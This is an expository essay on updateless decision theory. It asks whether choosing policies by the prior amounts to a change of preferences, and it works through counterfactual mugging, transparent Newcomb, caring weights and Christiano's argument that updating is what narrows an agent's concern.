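# Is updateless policy selection a disguised change of preferences?

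## Updateless and updating agents

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given goals and beliefs ought to choose. In its usual versions, the agent learns what it can about its situation, revises its beliefs, and then picks the act that looks best. Updateless decision theory, which was developed on an internet forum in 2009, leaves out the revision. An updateless agent chooses the rule of conduct that looked best before it learned anything, and follows that rule even when it now knows that doing so will only make it worse off.

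Some writers think an updateless agent has unusual goals, because it acts as if it cared about versions of itself that might have existed. Others hold that its goals are ordinary and only its way of choosing is new. If the two descriptions are equivalent, an agent that commits to updateless choice has in effect changed its preferences.

### Priors, updating and policies

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The standard examples count a dollar as one unit of utility. The prior is the set of probabilities an agent gives to possible worlds before it makes any observation. An agent updates by dropping every world that conflicts with its observations and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they again sum to one. For example, an agent that gave heads and tails a probability of one half each gives tails a probability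 of one after seeing tails.

Expected utility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines it, is the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An updating agent applies this to acts. Having observed o, it picks the act a with the highest value of

Σ P(w | o) × U(a, w)

where w runs over the possible worlds, P(w | o) is the revised probability of w, and U(a, w) is the utility of what happens in w if the agent does a.

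A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. An updateless agent picks the policy π with the highest value of

Σ P(w) × U(π, w)

and then does what that policy prescribes for the observation it has in fact made. It does not shut its eyes to evidence, because it still has to look up the right entry in the policy. What it declines to do is reweigh the worlds before choosing the policy. The definition changes two things at once, the object of choice and the probabilities, and MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that both changes are necessary. An agent that first ruled out heads and then compared whole policies would count only what each policy yields on tails, and would act much as any updating agent does.

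The two sums usually favour the same acts. If an agent's response to one observation makes no difference in worlds where it would have observed something else, the best policy consists of the acts an updating agent would choose after each observation. The sums favour different acts when events in one world depend on what the agent would do in another, and the usual way to construct such a case is to include a predictor.

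The best-known predictor appears in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The problem divides the two main schools of decision theory, which differ over how to read the "if" in "what happens if the agent does a".

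A causal decision theorist ranks acts by what they would cause, holding fixed whatever the acts cannot influence. She takes both boxes, because the million is already there or already absent, and taking both gets her an extra $1,000 either way. An evidential decision theorist ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that she had done them, using probabilities conditional on each act. She takes only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is inside.

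### Counterfactual mugging

The usual forms of both schools update, and they give the same answer in the case that did most to motivate the updateless alternative. Vladimir Nesov described it in a 2009 forum post, *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a perfectly honest being who can predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is now asking for the money.

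By the prior, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. An updating agent refuses, whether it reasons causally or evidentially, so long as it is sure that it is facing the real Omega and is not a figure inside one of Omega's predictions. An updateless agent pays. The beneficiary of its policy is a counterfactual self, meaning the agent as it would have been had it observed something else, and on tails that self never gets to collect.

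Nesov rules out several easy reasons to pay. The agent hears of the game only after the toss, so it could not have bound itself by contract. The offer will never recur, so the agent has no reason to build a reputation. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so that readers who believe in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics cannot suppose that a sizeable share of branches contains a copy of the agent that received $10,000.

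The result does not require a perfect predictor or a fair coin. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q, whichever policy the agent has, paying has the higher expected payoff under the prior when q exceeds 50.5 per cent. With a perfect predictor and a biased coin, paying is better when the prior chance of heads is above 1 in 101. The result also depends on the rest of the prior. One reader of the post imagined a rival being, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. An agent certain to meet one of the two should adopt a policy of paying only if its prior chance of meeting No-mega is below about a third. An updateless agent continues to use that prior chance after Omega has appeared and No-mega has not.

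The case also shows that an updating agent can be dynamically inconsistent, meaning that when the time comes to act, it no longer wants to do what it earlier planned to do in that situation. Before the toss, an updating agent that knew of the game would gladly sign a contract to pay on tails, but after the coin landed tails it would want to cancel the contract.

### Transparent Newcomb

A second case is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. Here the agent's own policy, instead of a coin, determines what it sees. The small box always holds $1,000. The big box holds $10,000 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would not take the small box, whatever it saw in the big one, and is empty otherwise. The agent looks at both boxes before choosing.

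Whatever an updating agent sees, it ends up $1,000 richer by also taking the small box, so it always does. The predictor foresees this, so the agent finds the big box empty. The table lists the expected value of each of the four possible policies under the prior, for a perfect predictor and for one that errs one time in a hundred about any policy.

| Policy | Perfect predictor | 99% accurate predictor |
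|---|---|---|
| Never take the small box | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| Take it only if the big box is empty | $1,000 | $1,090 |
| Take it only if the big box is full | $0 | $110 |
| Always take it | $1,000 | $1,100 |

The updateless agent never takes the small box and usually leaves with $10,000. With the fallible predictor, though, the agent will occasionally find the big box empty, still leave the $1,000, and get nothing.

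That last sacrifice comes from the word "never" in the predictor's rule. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a milder rule, with $1,000,000 at stake. The predictor fills the big box if it foresees that the agent would leave the small one on seeing both full. An agent can satisfy this rule and still take the $1,000 whenever the big box is empty. Both versions are coherent because the predictor forecasts a policy, or part of one. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a predictor that tried to forecast the act itself could meet an agent who takes the small box exactly when the big one is full, and every forecast about that agent would be false.

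### Where the theory came from

Five months after Nesov's post left the puzzle open, Wei Dai answered it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on the same forum, LessWrong, in August 2009. Dai treated the question as one about how to design an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm, S, receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output. Dai models possible universes as programs, some of which run S. For each output it might return on X, S works out what would happen in all those programs, and it returns the output whose overall consequences it most prefers.

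This procedure has no updating step. If a program never feeds X to S, and nothing in it depends on what S would do with X, it runs the same way whichever output S picks. It therefore doesn't affect the comparison between outputs, even though its probability is never set to zero. In counterfactual mugging, the program for the lucky side of the coin does affect the comparison, because Omega's prediction depends on S's answer. In 2010 Dai amended the theory so that the agent selects a whole policy at once instead of an output for the input it has received.

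In the original post, Dai introduces the probability distribution over programs as part of a way to represent the agent's preferences, and describes S as having a list of programs "that it cares about". The weights in the sum could therefore be read from the start as either degrees of belief or degrees of concern.

The idea of choosing policies rather than acts is older than the name "updateless". In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued for it in 1994, and note that Christopher Meacham described a procedure close to Dai's in a 2010 paper. They also distinguish policy selection from another idea in Dai's theory, which concerns how the agent's choice connects with the rest of the world.

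Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines the same two ideas. An agent following it treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. When it sees a full box, it asks what the function should return for the input "full", given that the predictor has been working out the same thing, rather than conditioning on the box being full. Yudkowsky and Soares's main equation selects a single act for the observation at hand, but they prefer a version that selects whole policies, which is very close to Dai's theory. MacDermott and colleagues note that Dai meant his theory to be evidential, but they find the two theories difficult to compare because neither has a full formal definition.

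### Two separate choices

Discussions of these theories often conflate two choices. One is whether to update, and the other is whether to count causal, evidential or logical dependence between act and world. Logical dependence links an agent's act to a prediction or copy of the agent that runs the same reasoning, without either causally influencing the other. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to two calculators adding the same numbers on opposite sides of the globe, which must show the same result if both work properly.

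A prisoner's dilemma between exact copies isolates this second choice. In their version, each copy gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The copies are in separate rooms and observe nothing before choosing, so they have nothing to update on, but the theories still disagree. A causal reasoner defects because its act cannot influence the other room, while an agent that attends to logical dependence cooperates because the same reasoning will produce the same act in both rooms.

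Combining the two choices gives six theories. MacDermott and colleagues worked out what each theory implies in three problems. For transparent Newcomb, they used the version with the milder rule and a full big box.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, updating | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Causal, updating | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
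| Logical, updating | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Evidential, updateless | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Causal, updateless | one box | one box | defect |
| Logical, updateless (functional decision theory) | one box | one box | cooperate |

The middle column, which covers counterfactual mugging, depends only on whether the agent updates, and the last column depends only on the kind of dependence. Timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory that Yudkowsky proposed in 2010, used logical dependence but still refused to pay Omega. According to the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, this is why its successors replaced it. Conversely, a causal decision theorist who chooses policies by the prior can pay Omega and still defect against a copy. The question of what updatelessness does to an agent's goals therefore arises for all three kinds of dependence,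 and a reader can consider it without first settling Newcomb's problem.

### One question in two forms

Suppose an updating agent becomes updateless before any coin is tossed, then later sees tails and pays Omega $100. If it had kept updating, it would have kept the money. But an updating agent would also pay if it cared enough about its counterfactual self in the heads case, so becoming updateless can be seen as a change in the agent's goals.

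Before the toss, the agent gave equal weight to how it would fare on heads and on tails, and it thought losing $100 on tails was worth it for $10,000 on heads. An agent that updates on seeing tails stops giving any weight to heads. This is usually described as learning something, but one could also say that the agent has stopped caring about its counterpart on heads, in which case the updateless agent is the one whose goals haven't changed.

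One can also reject both descriptions. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a causal agent that would bind itself to cooperate before someone copies it but would defect afterwards. They hold that its preferences stay the same throughout and that only the standpoint from which it evaluates its options changes. The dispute is therefore about whether an agent's goals change when it becomes updateless, when it updates (in which case becoming updateless prevents the change), or at neither point.

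## How a policy choice translates into concern for unrealised worlds

Everyone in this dispute can accept the algebra that rewrites an updateless agent's choice of policy as a choice of act by an updating agent with unusual preferences.

### Weighing worlds by their odds

An updateless agent ranks policies by Σ P(w) × U(π, w). McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, points out that the agent can do this sum once, before any input arrives, and afterwards need only look up the answer. Counterfactual mugging has two worlds, heads and tails, and the policy has one entry to settle: the act a when Omega asks for the money. Let U_T(a) be what that entry yields in the tails world and U_H(a) what it yields in the heads world. The agent then maximises

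P(tails) × U_T(a) + P(heads) × U_H(a)

Dividing every option's score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. Dividing by P(tails) gives

U_T(a) + [P(heads) / P(tails)] × U_H(a)

An updating agent that has seen tails could maximise this too. It is certain of tails, so the first term counts in full. The second term is the value it places on events in a world it knows is not real. The fraction in brackets is a caring weight, meaning how much an agent values what happens in a world, whether or not it believes that world is real. Here that weight equals the prior odds of heads against tails.

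The table applies both formulas to three versions of the case. Paying costs $100 in each, Omega predicts perfectly, and refusing scores zero.

| Prior chance of tails | Prize on heads | Caring weight on heads | Paying, weighted by the odds | Paying, by the prior | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $10,000 | 1 | $9,900 | $4,950 | pay |
| 0.9 | $10,000 | 1/9 | about $1,011 | $910 | pay |
| 0.9 | $800 | 1/9 | about −$11 | −$10 | refuse |

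In the second row, for example, the counterfactual self's $10,000 counts as $1,111, and subtracting the $100 leaves $1,011. The expected value under the prior is 0.1 × $10,000 − 0.9 × $100 = $910, which is nine tenths of $1,011. With this coin, the agent breaks even at a prize of $900.

The weight depends on what the agent has seen. An agent with the same prior that saw heads would give the tails world a weight of 9. After a very unlikely observation, the weight becomes very large. Benja Fallenstein (2014) describes such a case in *SUDT*, in a version of the mugging where Omega's coin had one chance in a thousand of landing heads and did so. The agent must choose H or T. If it chooses H, Omega creates a benevolent AI, and if it chooses T, Omega destroys the world. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have predicted this choice and done the reverse. An updateless agent chooses T, because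 that policy had a 99.9 per cent chance of a good outcome. The translation gives an updating agent a caring weight of 999 on the unreal world. Any weight above 1 would lead it to the same choice, because the stakes in the two worlds are equal, but any such weight means caring more about an unreal world than about its own.

The algebra also assumes that a policy's value is a sum with one term for each world. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where Dai first set out the theory, does not require this. Its utility function takes the histories of all the worlds together, and it splits into probabilities and separate utilities only if the agent's preferences about each world are independent of what happens in the others. An agent that wanted its heads self and its tails self to end up equally rich would violate that condition, and no set of odds would represent its preferences. The derivation also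 does not cover problems in which several selves must each choose. In those problems, the selves' concern for one another may not be enough to coordinate them.

### Influence as well as concern

The heads term matters only if U_H(a) differs between paying and refusing. Let s be the amount by which paying, compared with refusing, raises the chance that the heads self gets the prize. With the original stakes, paying is better when

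[P(heads) / P(tails)] × s × $10,000 > $100

For an agent that counts logical dependence, s is 1 if Omega predicts perfectly and 2q − 1 if Omega is right with probability q. For a causal reasoner who has already seen tails, s is zero, because handing over $100 causes nothing in the heads world. She therefore keeps the money, however large a caring weight she gives her counterfactual self's fortunes.

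In Dai's program for the case, the branch with the prize runs Omega's prediction routine with the agent's algorithm as input, but never runs the algorithm itself. It adds $10,000 if the routine predicts that the agent will pay. The agent should pay only if it concludes that paying makes this prediction sufficiently more likely, so it needs some view about how its own computation relates to Omega's.

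An updating agent therefore needs more than new goals to imitate an updateless one. A causal decision theorist can pay Omega if she settles on a policy before Omega makes its prediction, because the policy then helps to cause the prediction. If she updates before comparing acts, her act can no longer causally affect the prize, and odds-weighted preferences do not change that. Those preferences reproduce the updateless choice only in an agent that also counts logical or evidential dependence between its act and the prediction.

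DiGiovanni relies on this gap in *Against dynamic consistency* when he considers an objection about transparent Newcomb. The objection is that the later self shares the earlier self's values, and so also wants both of them to receive the million. DiGiovanni agrees, but replies that the later self is certain of what the box contains and cannot make the million any likelier by leaving the other box. Someone who thinks an agent can have influence through logical dependence across worlds it has ruled out would reject this reply, whatever the two selves care about.

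### Worlds instead of observers

In transparent Newcomb, the agent's policy helps determine what it sees. The probability of the observation therefore depends on the policy, and dividing by that probability can change how the options rank.

An agent faces the predictor that errs one time in a hundred. It would leave the small box if it saw the big one full, but it sees the big box empty and must decide whether to take the $1,000. By the prior, the better policy is to leave it. Even if the agent cares about the counterpart who sees a full box as much as it cares about itself, that concern gives it no reason to leave the $1,000, because the counterpart gets $10,000 by leaving the small box, whatever the agent does on seeing an empty one. The agent's choice affects only how likely such a counterpart is to exist.

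The translation works again if the agent attaches its concern to worlds it can describe without mentioning its policy. In this case, these are a world where the predictor is right and a world where it is wrong.

| Act on seeing an empty box | Predictor right (weight 0.99) | Predictor wrong (weight 0.01) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | sees a full box, gets $10,000 | sees an empty box, gets nothing | $9,900 |
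| Take the $1,000 | sees an empty box, gets $1,000 | sees a full box, gets $10,000 | $1,090 |

The weights now stay the same whichever policy the agent picks, and the agent's observation is an event within a world. Leaving the $1,000 gains $9,000 if the predictor is right and loses $10,000 if it is wrong, so an updating agent leaves it if it cares at least about 1.11 times as much about the world in which the predictor is right. The prior odds give that world 99 times the weight of the other, even though nobody in it sees an empty box if the agent leaves the money. Fallenstein's formal theory has the same structure, since it assigns an outcome to each pair of a world and a policy and does not record which situations anyone actually experiences.

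One can also try to do the reverse and describe updating as a peculiar set of values. In the discussion below the post, Fallenstein considers an agent that assigns the same utility, c, to every outcome in which the observer now making the decision never has a conscious experience. In counterfactual mugging, this agent behaves exactly like an updating one. The heads term in its expected utility is c whether it pays or refuses, so that term doesn't affect its choice and it keeps its $100.

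Fallenstein notes that updating and indifference to worlds without oneself stop being equivalent when the choice determines whether the observer exists, as in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. If the agent would take the $1,000 on seeing an empty box, an observer sees one and gets $1,000. If it would leave the money, nobody ever sees an empty box, and the outcome is worth c. The agent therefore takes the money only if c is below $1,000, but updating does not determine the value of c.

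### The prior as a caring measure

The caring weight is a ratio of two probabilities, which most people would take to be the agent's earlier beliefs. Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), published four months after the first post on updateless decision theory, considers four readings of probability. The usual one is that a single possible world is real and probabilities express beliefs about which one it is. The second is that all possible worlds are real and probabilities express beliefs about which one the agent is in. The third is that worlds differ in how real they are and probabilities measure that. Dai leans towards the fourth, that all possible worlds are real and a world's probability is how much the agent cares about it. This reading doesn't change any expected utility calculation, because those calculations only use probabilities multiplied by utilities.

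Dai's argument concerns where the prior comes from. A prior describes an agent that has observed nothing, so it ought to express complete ignorance, yet any particular prior favours some worlds over others. One popular proposal treats the history of the world as the output of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, fed with random input. Different machines give different probabilities, and an agent with no information has no grounds for picking one. This arbitrariness is less awkward for a value than for a belief, because people generally accept that an agent may care about some things more than others. Dai concedes that treating the prior as a value adds another hard problem to the unsolved ones about values.

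If the prior is a set of caring weights, seeing tails does not show an agent that the heads world is unreal or give it a reason to care less about that world. The agent has then cared about its heads self for as long as it has held its other values. Abram Demski similarly writes in the comments on his *Geometric UDT* (2025) that probabilities in updateless decision theory feel like a "caring measure" over branches of possibility.

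A critic of Dai's post asked why anyone should care about simple, lawful worlds rather than worlds where everything happens to go their way, if there is no fact about which world is real. Dai answered that agents do not pick their caring weights for comfort, just as they do not rewrite their utility functions to make every outcome infinitely good. As a test, he proposed that if someone proved to you that all possible worlds are real, and you still would not put all your money into lottery tickets, you already care more about simple worlds.

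The critic called this a good point but offered another explanation. Wishing has never worked for him, and he took this as evidence that he lives in one particular simple world. On either explanation, we should expect people to keep ignoring the lottery. Whether anyone could tell a caring weight from a belief by looking at choices is a further question.

### Nosy preferences

Someone who cares about many worlds may still judge each by what happens inside it. Demski calls a preference "nosy" if it also covers what happens in worlds other than the one where the agent holds it.

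In Demski's example, an AI does not yet know what humans value. They are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The AI will learn which they value within seconds of being switched on, but it chooses its policy using its prior. In the nosy version, people who value rainbows care just as much about rainbows in the world where people value puppies as in their own, and vice versa.

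| Policy | Ordinary preferences | Nosy preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Make whichever thing people value | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever thing people do not value | 0 | 95 |

The updateless AI does what an updating one would do if its preferences are ordinary, but if they are nosy, it makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies. Demski thinks real human values may well be nosy. Someone might care about the patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical grid of cells that evolve by simple rules, and not only about the copies running on computers. That person already has preferences about something beyond the physical world.

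A commenter replied that rainbows are the right answer in the nosy version, since they take fewer resources and nobody minds which world they are in. Demski agreed, provided that the even split best describes what people want, in which case the prior weights represent concern. If the weights instead represent uncertain beliefs about a fixed set of true values, a universe of rainbows is a disaster that the AI could have avoided.

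The updating agent that pays Omega has nosy preferences too, because it is sure of tails and cares about heads. An updateless agent can also be nosy, and then the two kinds of concern add up. Suppose that in either world the agent values its counterpart's money at n times its own. If it chooses by the prior, its total weight on heads relative to tails is

[P(heads) + n × P(tails)] / [P(tails) + n × P(heads)]

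In the earlier case with the $800 prize and a coin with a 90 per cent chance of tails, an updating agent pays only if n is above one eighth. An updateless agent pays once n passes about 0.014, because the prior already provides most of the weight needed to justify paying. Being updateless and caring about counterfactual selves are therefore separate features of an agent, although either one can lead it to pay.

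### Selfish and altruistic values

In the mugging, the calculation assumes that the agent values the heads self's money. A commenter on Fallenstein's post described an agent that wants a good outcome in the world it inhabits and is indifferent to all others. In Fallenstein's version of the mugging, this agent chooses H and saves its own world, even though it picks its policy by the prior. Fallenstein accepted this result, arguing that an agent's values are part of the decision problem and that decision theory should not correct them.

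Armstrong (2017) works out how much depends on such values in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. He describes his theory as a special case of updateless and functional decision theory, for agents who are unsure which of several observers they are. His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin, then wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Between the two awakenings, they give her a drug that makes her forget the first. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should give heads a probability of one half or one third.

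Armstrong leaves that question aside and asks what she should pay for a coupon, on offer at each awakening, that is worth £1 if the coin landed tails. The coin keeps its prior probability of one half throughout. A Beauty who is devoted to some cause, and wants money only to further it, notices that she will buy twice on tails and once on heads. At a price of x her policy is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

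so she should pay up to about 67p. If she instead cares about the average welfare of her awakenings, the second coupon adds nothing to the average. Her policy is worth ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x, and she should pay up to 50p.

To analyse selfish preferences, Armstrong uses a version with two identical people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Only one of them exists if the coin lands heads, and both exist if it lands tails. The table shows how much Sleeping Beauty values each outcome when everyone who exists buys a coupon at price x.

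| Her values | Heads, only she exists (chance ¼) | Heads, only Snow White exists (¼) | Tails, both exist (½) | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | 67p |
| Average welfare | −x | −x | 1 − x | 50p |
| Selfish, physical | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 67p |
| Selfish, psychological | −x | −x | 1 − x | 50p |

The two selfish types differ over what counts as "me". On the physical definition, Sleeping Beauty cares about nobody in a world that contains only Snow White. On the psychological definition, she cares about whoever exists on heads, because that person has the same mind, but on tails she cares only about herself. The same policy-based method therefore gives the two selfish types different prices. For an agent who cares about the average, the highest price depends on who is included in it. Including one person whom the bet does not affect raises the price to 57p,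 and including a large population of such people brings it close to 67p.

The results for selfish agents also need a stronger assumption. For the altruists in the original story, Armstrong assumes only that an agent can commit itself to a later decision, provided its later self remembers the commitment and shares its preferences. Selfish copies have different preferences, even though they would describe them in the same words. Armstrong compares them to nationalists in different countries who all believe in "my country right or wrong". Such preferences are indexical, meaning their target depends on which person the agent turns out to be.

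In a comment on Fallenstein's post, Dai saw a difficulty here for updateless decision theory in general. He observed that two copies of an updateless agent inherit the same utility function and agree on how much copy 1 matters compared with copy 2, whereas each copy of an ordinary selfish person favours itself.

Armstrong avoids this by adding the principle that if two situations offer the same combinations of linked decisions, with the same utilities for each agent, the agents should decide alike in both. The physically selfish agent's expected utility is exactly half that of the agent who values total welfare, so the principle requires them to pay the same price. A causal decision theorist can object that the idea of linked decisions already assumes that one copy's choice bears on the other's. Armstrong replies that selfish agents could treat the principle as a deal from which they would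 all gain. That gives them a reason to want everyone to follow it, but a causal reasoner who has already woken up still has no causal reason to keep her side of the deal.

An agent's beliefs can't be inferred from prices like these alone. A Beauty who gives tails a probability of one half and counts both coupons will pay 67p, and so will one who gives tails two thirds and counts only the coupon in front of her. David Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) finds the same ambiguity in bets on experiences. On each awakening, Beauty chooses between a chocolate if the coin landed heads and a chocolate if a random draw succeeds, which happens with probability p. If eating two chocolates and forgetting both is twice as good as eating and forgetting one, she is indifferent when p is one third. If the second chocolate adds nothing, she is indifferent when p is about 0.382.

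## The view that updating is what changes preferences

The translation makes an updateless agent look like an ordinary one that has gained an extra concern for worlds it knows are unreal. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 forum post that the agent had this concern from the start and that updating removes it. He thinks it is unclear what one should do in transparent Newcomb because it is ambiguous what one wants. He also thinks a difference in preferences better explains the apparent disagreement between evidential and updateless decision theory. In an earlier interview with Robert Wiblin, excerpted in *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, he separated the question of updating from the one that divides causal and evidential theorists, and called the dispute over updating largely semantic.

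### The creature that changes at midnight

Christiano begins with a creature that pursues its goals rationally on any given day, but whose goals change completely every midnight. On Monday it wants to create art and beauty, and on Tuesday joy and happiness. The creature isn't irrational when it drops Monday's projects on Tuesday. On Monday it foresees the change and would prevent it if it could, because an agent with other aims is about to take its place. Christiano thinks it is a matter of semantics whether we call the creature one agent or a sequence of agents.

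*Updateless Decision Theory*, LessWrong's reference page by abramdemski and JoshuaFox, introduces dynamic inconsistency with a milder case from behavioural economics. A hyperbolic discounter values rewards less in proportion to their distance in time. She finds $100 in one week as good as $200 in two weeks, but if both dates are a year further off, she much prefers the $200. As the dates approach, she loses that preference, although she has learned nothing new.

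Monday's wish to stop the change gives the creature no reason on Tuesday to go back to making art. An unstable agent by definition wants to change itself, but Christiano sees no further reason for one day's agent to serve another's goals. He mentions two possible exceptions. The Tuesday creature might think its choice correlates with Monday's, and so treat Wednesday's creature as it would like Monday's to have treated it. Or it might repay Monday's creature for preparations made because that creature predicted repayment. A commenter objected that both exceptions require updateless reasoning, since an updating creature that already knows how helpful Monday's was has nothing to gain by being generous. Christiano agreed, and said that readers with no sympathy for updateless theory could ignore the passage.

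### The bell and the two cities

Christiano thinks people resemble this creature without noticing. He cares a great deal about his own future and much less about how his life might otherwise have gone. He would treat those other possible versions of himself much as he would treat another person very like him.

Suppose that at 7 AM Paul thinks there is an even chance that a bell will ring at 8. He is indifferent between the Paul who hears the bell stubbing his toe and the Paul who hears nothing stubbing his. At 8:01, having heard the bell, he strongly prefers that the Paul who hears nothing stub his toe.

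Christiano changes the story to answer the objection that he always cared about what happens to Paul and has now learned which possibility is real. In the new version, someone duplicates him at 7 AM and sends the two copies to different cities, and the bell will ring in only one of them. Until 8, each copy cares equally about the happiness of both Pauls. When a copy hears the bell, he begins to favour the Paul in the city where it rang. Both Pauls are real throughout, so he has not learned that the other Paul's toe doesn't exist.

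Christiano goes back to the moment before the copying, because one could still say that each copy cared only about himself and did not know which of the two he was. The original Paul knows that there will soon be two of him and that one will hear a bell, and he cares about both copies. At some point between the copying and the bell, each copy comes to care only about himself.

Christiano last considers the reply that the original Paul cared only about himself and was unsure which copy he would become. Christiano doubts that there is a fact about which copy Paul would become. He also thinks that the disagreement is by this stage only about words. One can say that Paul's preferences change, or that they stay fixed on "the real me" while the meaning of that phrase changes. Christiano does not claim that rationality requires this narrowing of concern. Other minds might care equally about all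 creatures, or about all the nearby copies of themselves.

Stubbed toes suit the argument better than money, which can give a different result. Someone who would use any extra money to improve the world doesn't mind which copy spends it. In the version with two cities, he will pay $1 to give his counterpart $2 both before and after the bell. With only one city, his choice depends on whether he still cares about the people in a world that might have been. Christiano thinks a rational mind could care about them or not, though most people are at least somewhat inclined to care only about the people in the actual world.

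| What he cares about | After the bell, with two copies in two cities | After the bell, with one city |
|---|---|---|
| His own comfort | concern narrows to one copy | concern narrows to the self who heard the bell |
| The good that money can do | no change | varies from person to person |

Intuitions about the bottom right-hand cell also vary with the source of the uncertainty. If the bell depended on objective chance, one can imagine copies of Paul on distant planets, or on other branches of reality, for whom it did not ring. This isn't possible if the bell depended on a mathematical fact that Paul didn't know, because that fact would be the same everywhere.

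### The empty box

Christiano then applies this to a selfish player in transparent Newcomb who sees $1,000 in the small box and nothing in the big one. None of the futures still open to her contains $10,000, so she has a good case for taking the $1,000. Before looking, she would have preferred to commit to never taking it. If she is an evidential decision theorist, she could also have kept her eyes closed, left the small box as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and received $10,000.

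According to Christiano, her preferences change when she sees the empty box. Until then she cared about all her possible selves, weighted by their probability, but now she does not care at all about the selves who saw a full box, and she is in conflict with people almost exactly like her. The same thing happened to the creature at midnight, except that her change was caused by information, so closing her eyes would have prevented it.

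One commenter pointed out that this diagnosis needs a small correction. Leaving the $1,000 makes the selves who see a full box more likely to exist but no richer, so she must have stopped caring whether the world contains such selves.

The conflict is clearest if the predictor runs detailed simulations. There are then three copies of the player: a simulated one who sees an empty box, a simulated one who sees a full box, and a real one outside. A player who sees an empty box may therefore be simulated. If she is selfish, she still takes the $1,000, because Christiano gives her a 50 per cent chance of being real and gaining it, and leaving it could only benefit someone else. If she wants the money to do good, she may leave it, reasoning that a real person outside will then probably get $10,000.

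Her reasoning assumes that the predictor is simulating her to prepare the usual game. Another commenter imagined a predictor preparing the opposite one, in which the big box is full only for people who would take the small box. In that case she helps the real player by taking the $1,000.

Taken to the extreme, this kind of doubt would prevent all updating. Whenever an agent's response to some observation matters in worlds where nobody makes that observation, the agent could suppose that it is the hypothetical observer. Causal, evidential and updateless decision theory would then recommend the same acts to agents without indexical preferences. Christiano takes an intermediate position. He reasons about worlds that he "knows" don't exist, but justifies this partly by uncertainty about whether his own world is the real one.

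### Which agent has changed

People who call updateless choice in counterfactual mugging a disguised change of preferences compare the updateless agent with a selfish updating agent after the toss, when the updating agent no longer gives any weight to its heads self. But both agents had the same preferences before the toss, and the updating agent has lost some of them while the updateless agent has kept them.

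Martín Soto, who has worked on updateless decision theory with Demski, makes a similar remark about a mugging with a $1,000 prize. He writes that an agent that updates on the coin stops "caring" about one of the two worlds. He calls this "not so different from our utility function changing", since the agent used to maximise its utility in two worlds and now does so in one. He puts "caring" in quotation marks and claims only a resemblance.

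Nesov has described causal decision theory in the same way. One can think of a causal reasoner as unable to control events outside its own future, or as not caring about them. On the second description, it loses more of its values as more events fall outside its future. It can stop the loss by late commitment, which means committing at some date to the policy it prefers at that date and following it from then on. But this does not restore the values it has already lost.

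Christiano believes that his altruistic preferences stay roughly stable when he learns which world he is in, but that his indexical preferences don't. He is "tentatively comfortable" using updateless decision theory, and he no longer finds updating plausible as a fundamental principle. He doesn't conclude that everyone has reason to be updateless.

Christiano also finds weak one of the usual arguments for leaving the small box, the argument from reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable if it has no wish to change how it makes decisions. A player who would take the $1,000 is not, because beforehand she would gladly have changed. But if her preferences are different once she has seen the box, then her earlier wish to bind herself is like the creature's wish on Monday to bind itself on Tuesday, and it gives her no reason to leave the money now. If Christiano is right, updateless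 agents have not changed their goals, but one argument that updating agents ought to imitate them is weaker.

### Whether only beliefs changed

A critic can insist that the player who has seen the box has the same values as before and better information. DiGiovanni likewise holds that the earlier and later selves in such conflicts mostly share their values and differ in their evidence. The duplication story is a strong answer to this view in the case of copies, because both Pauls exist and the original Paul was not missing any information about what would happen to them.

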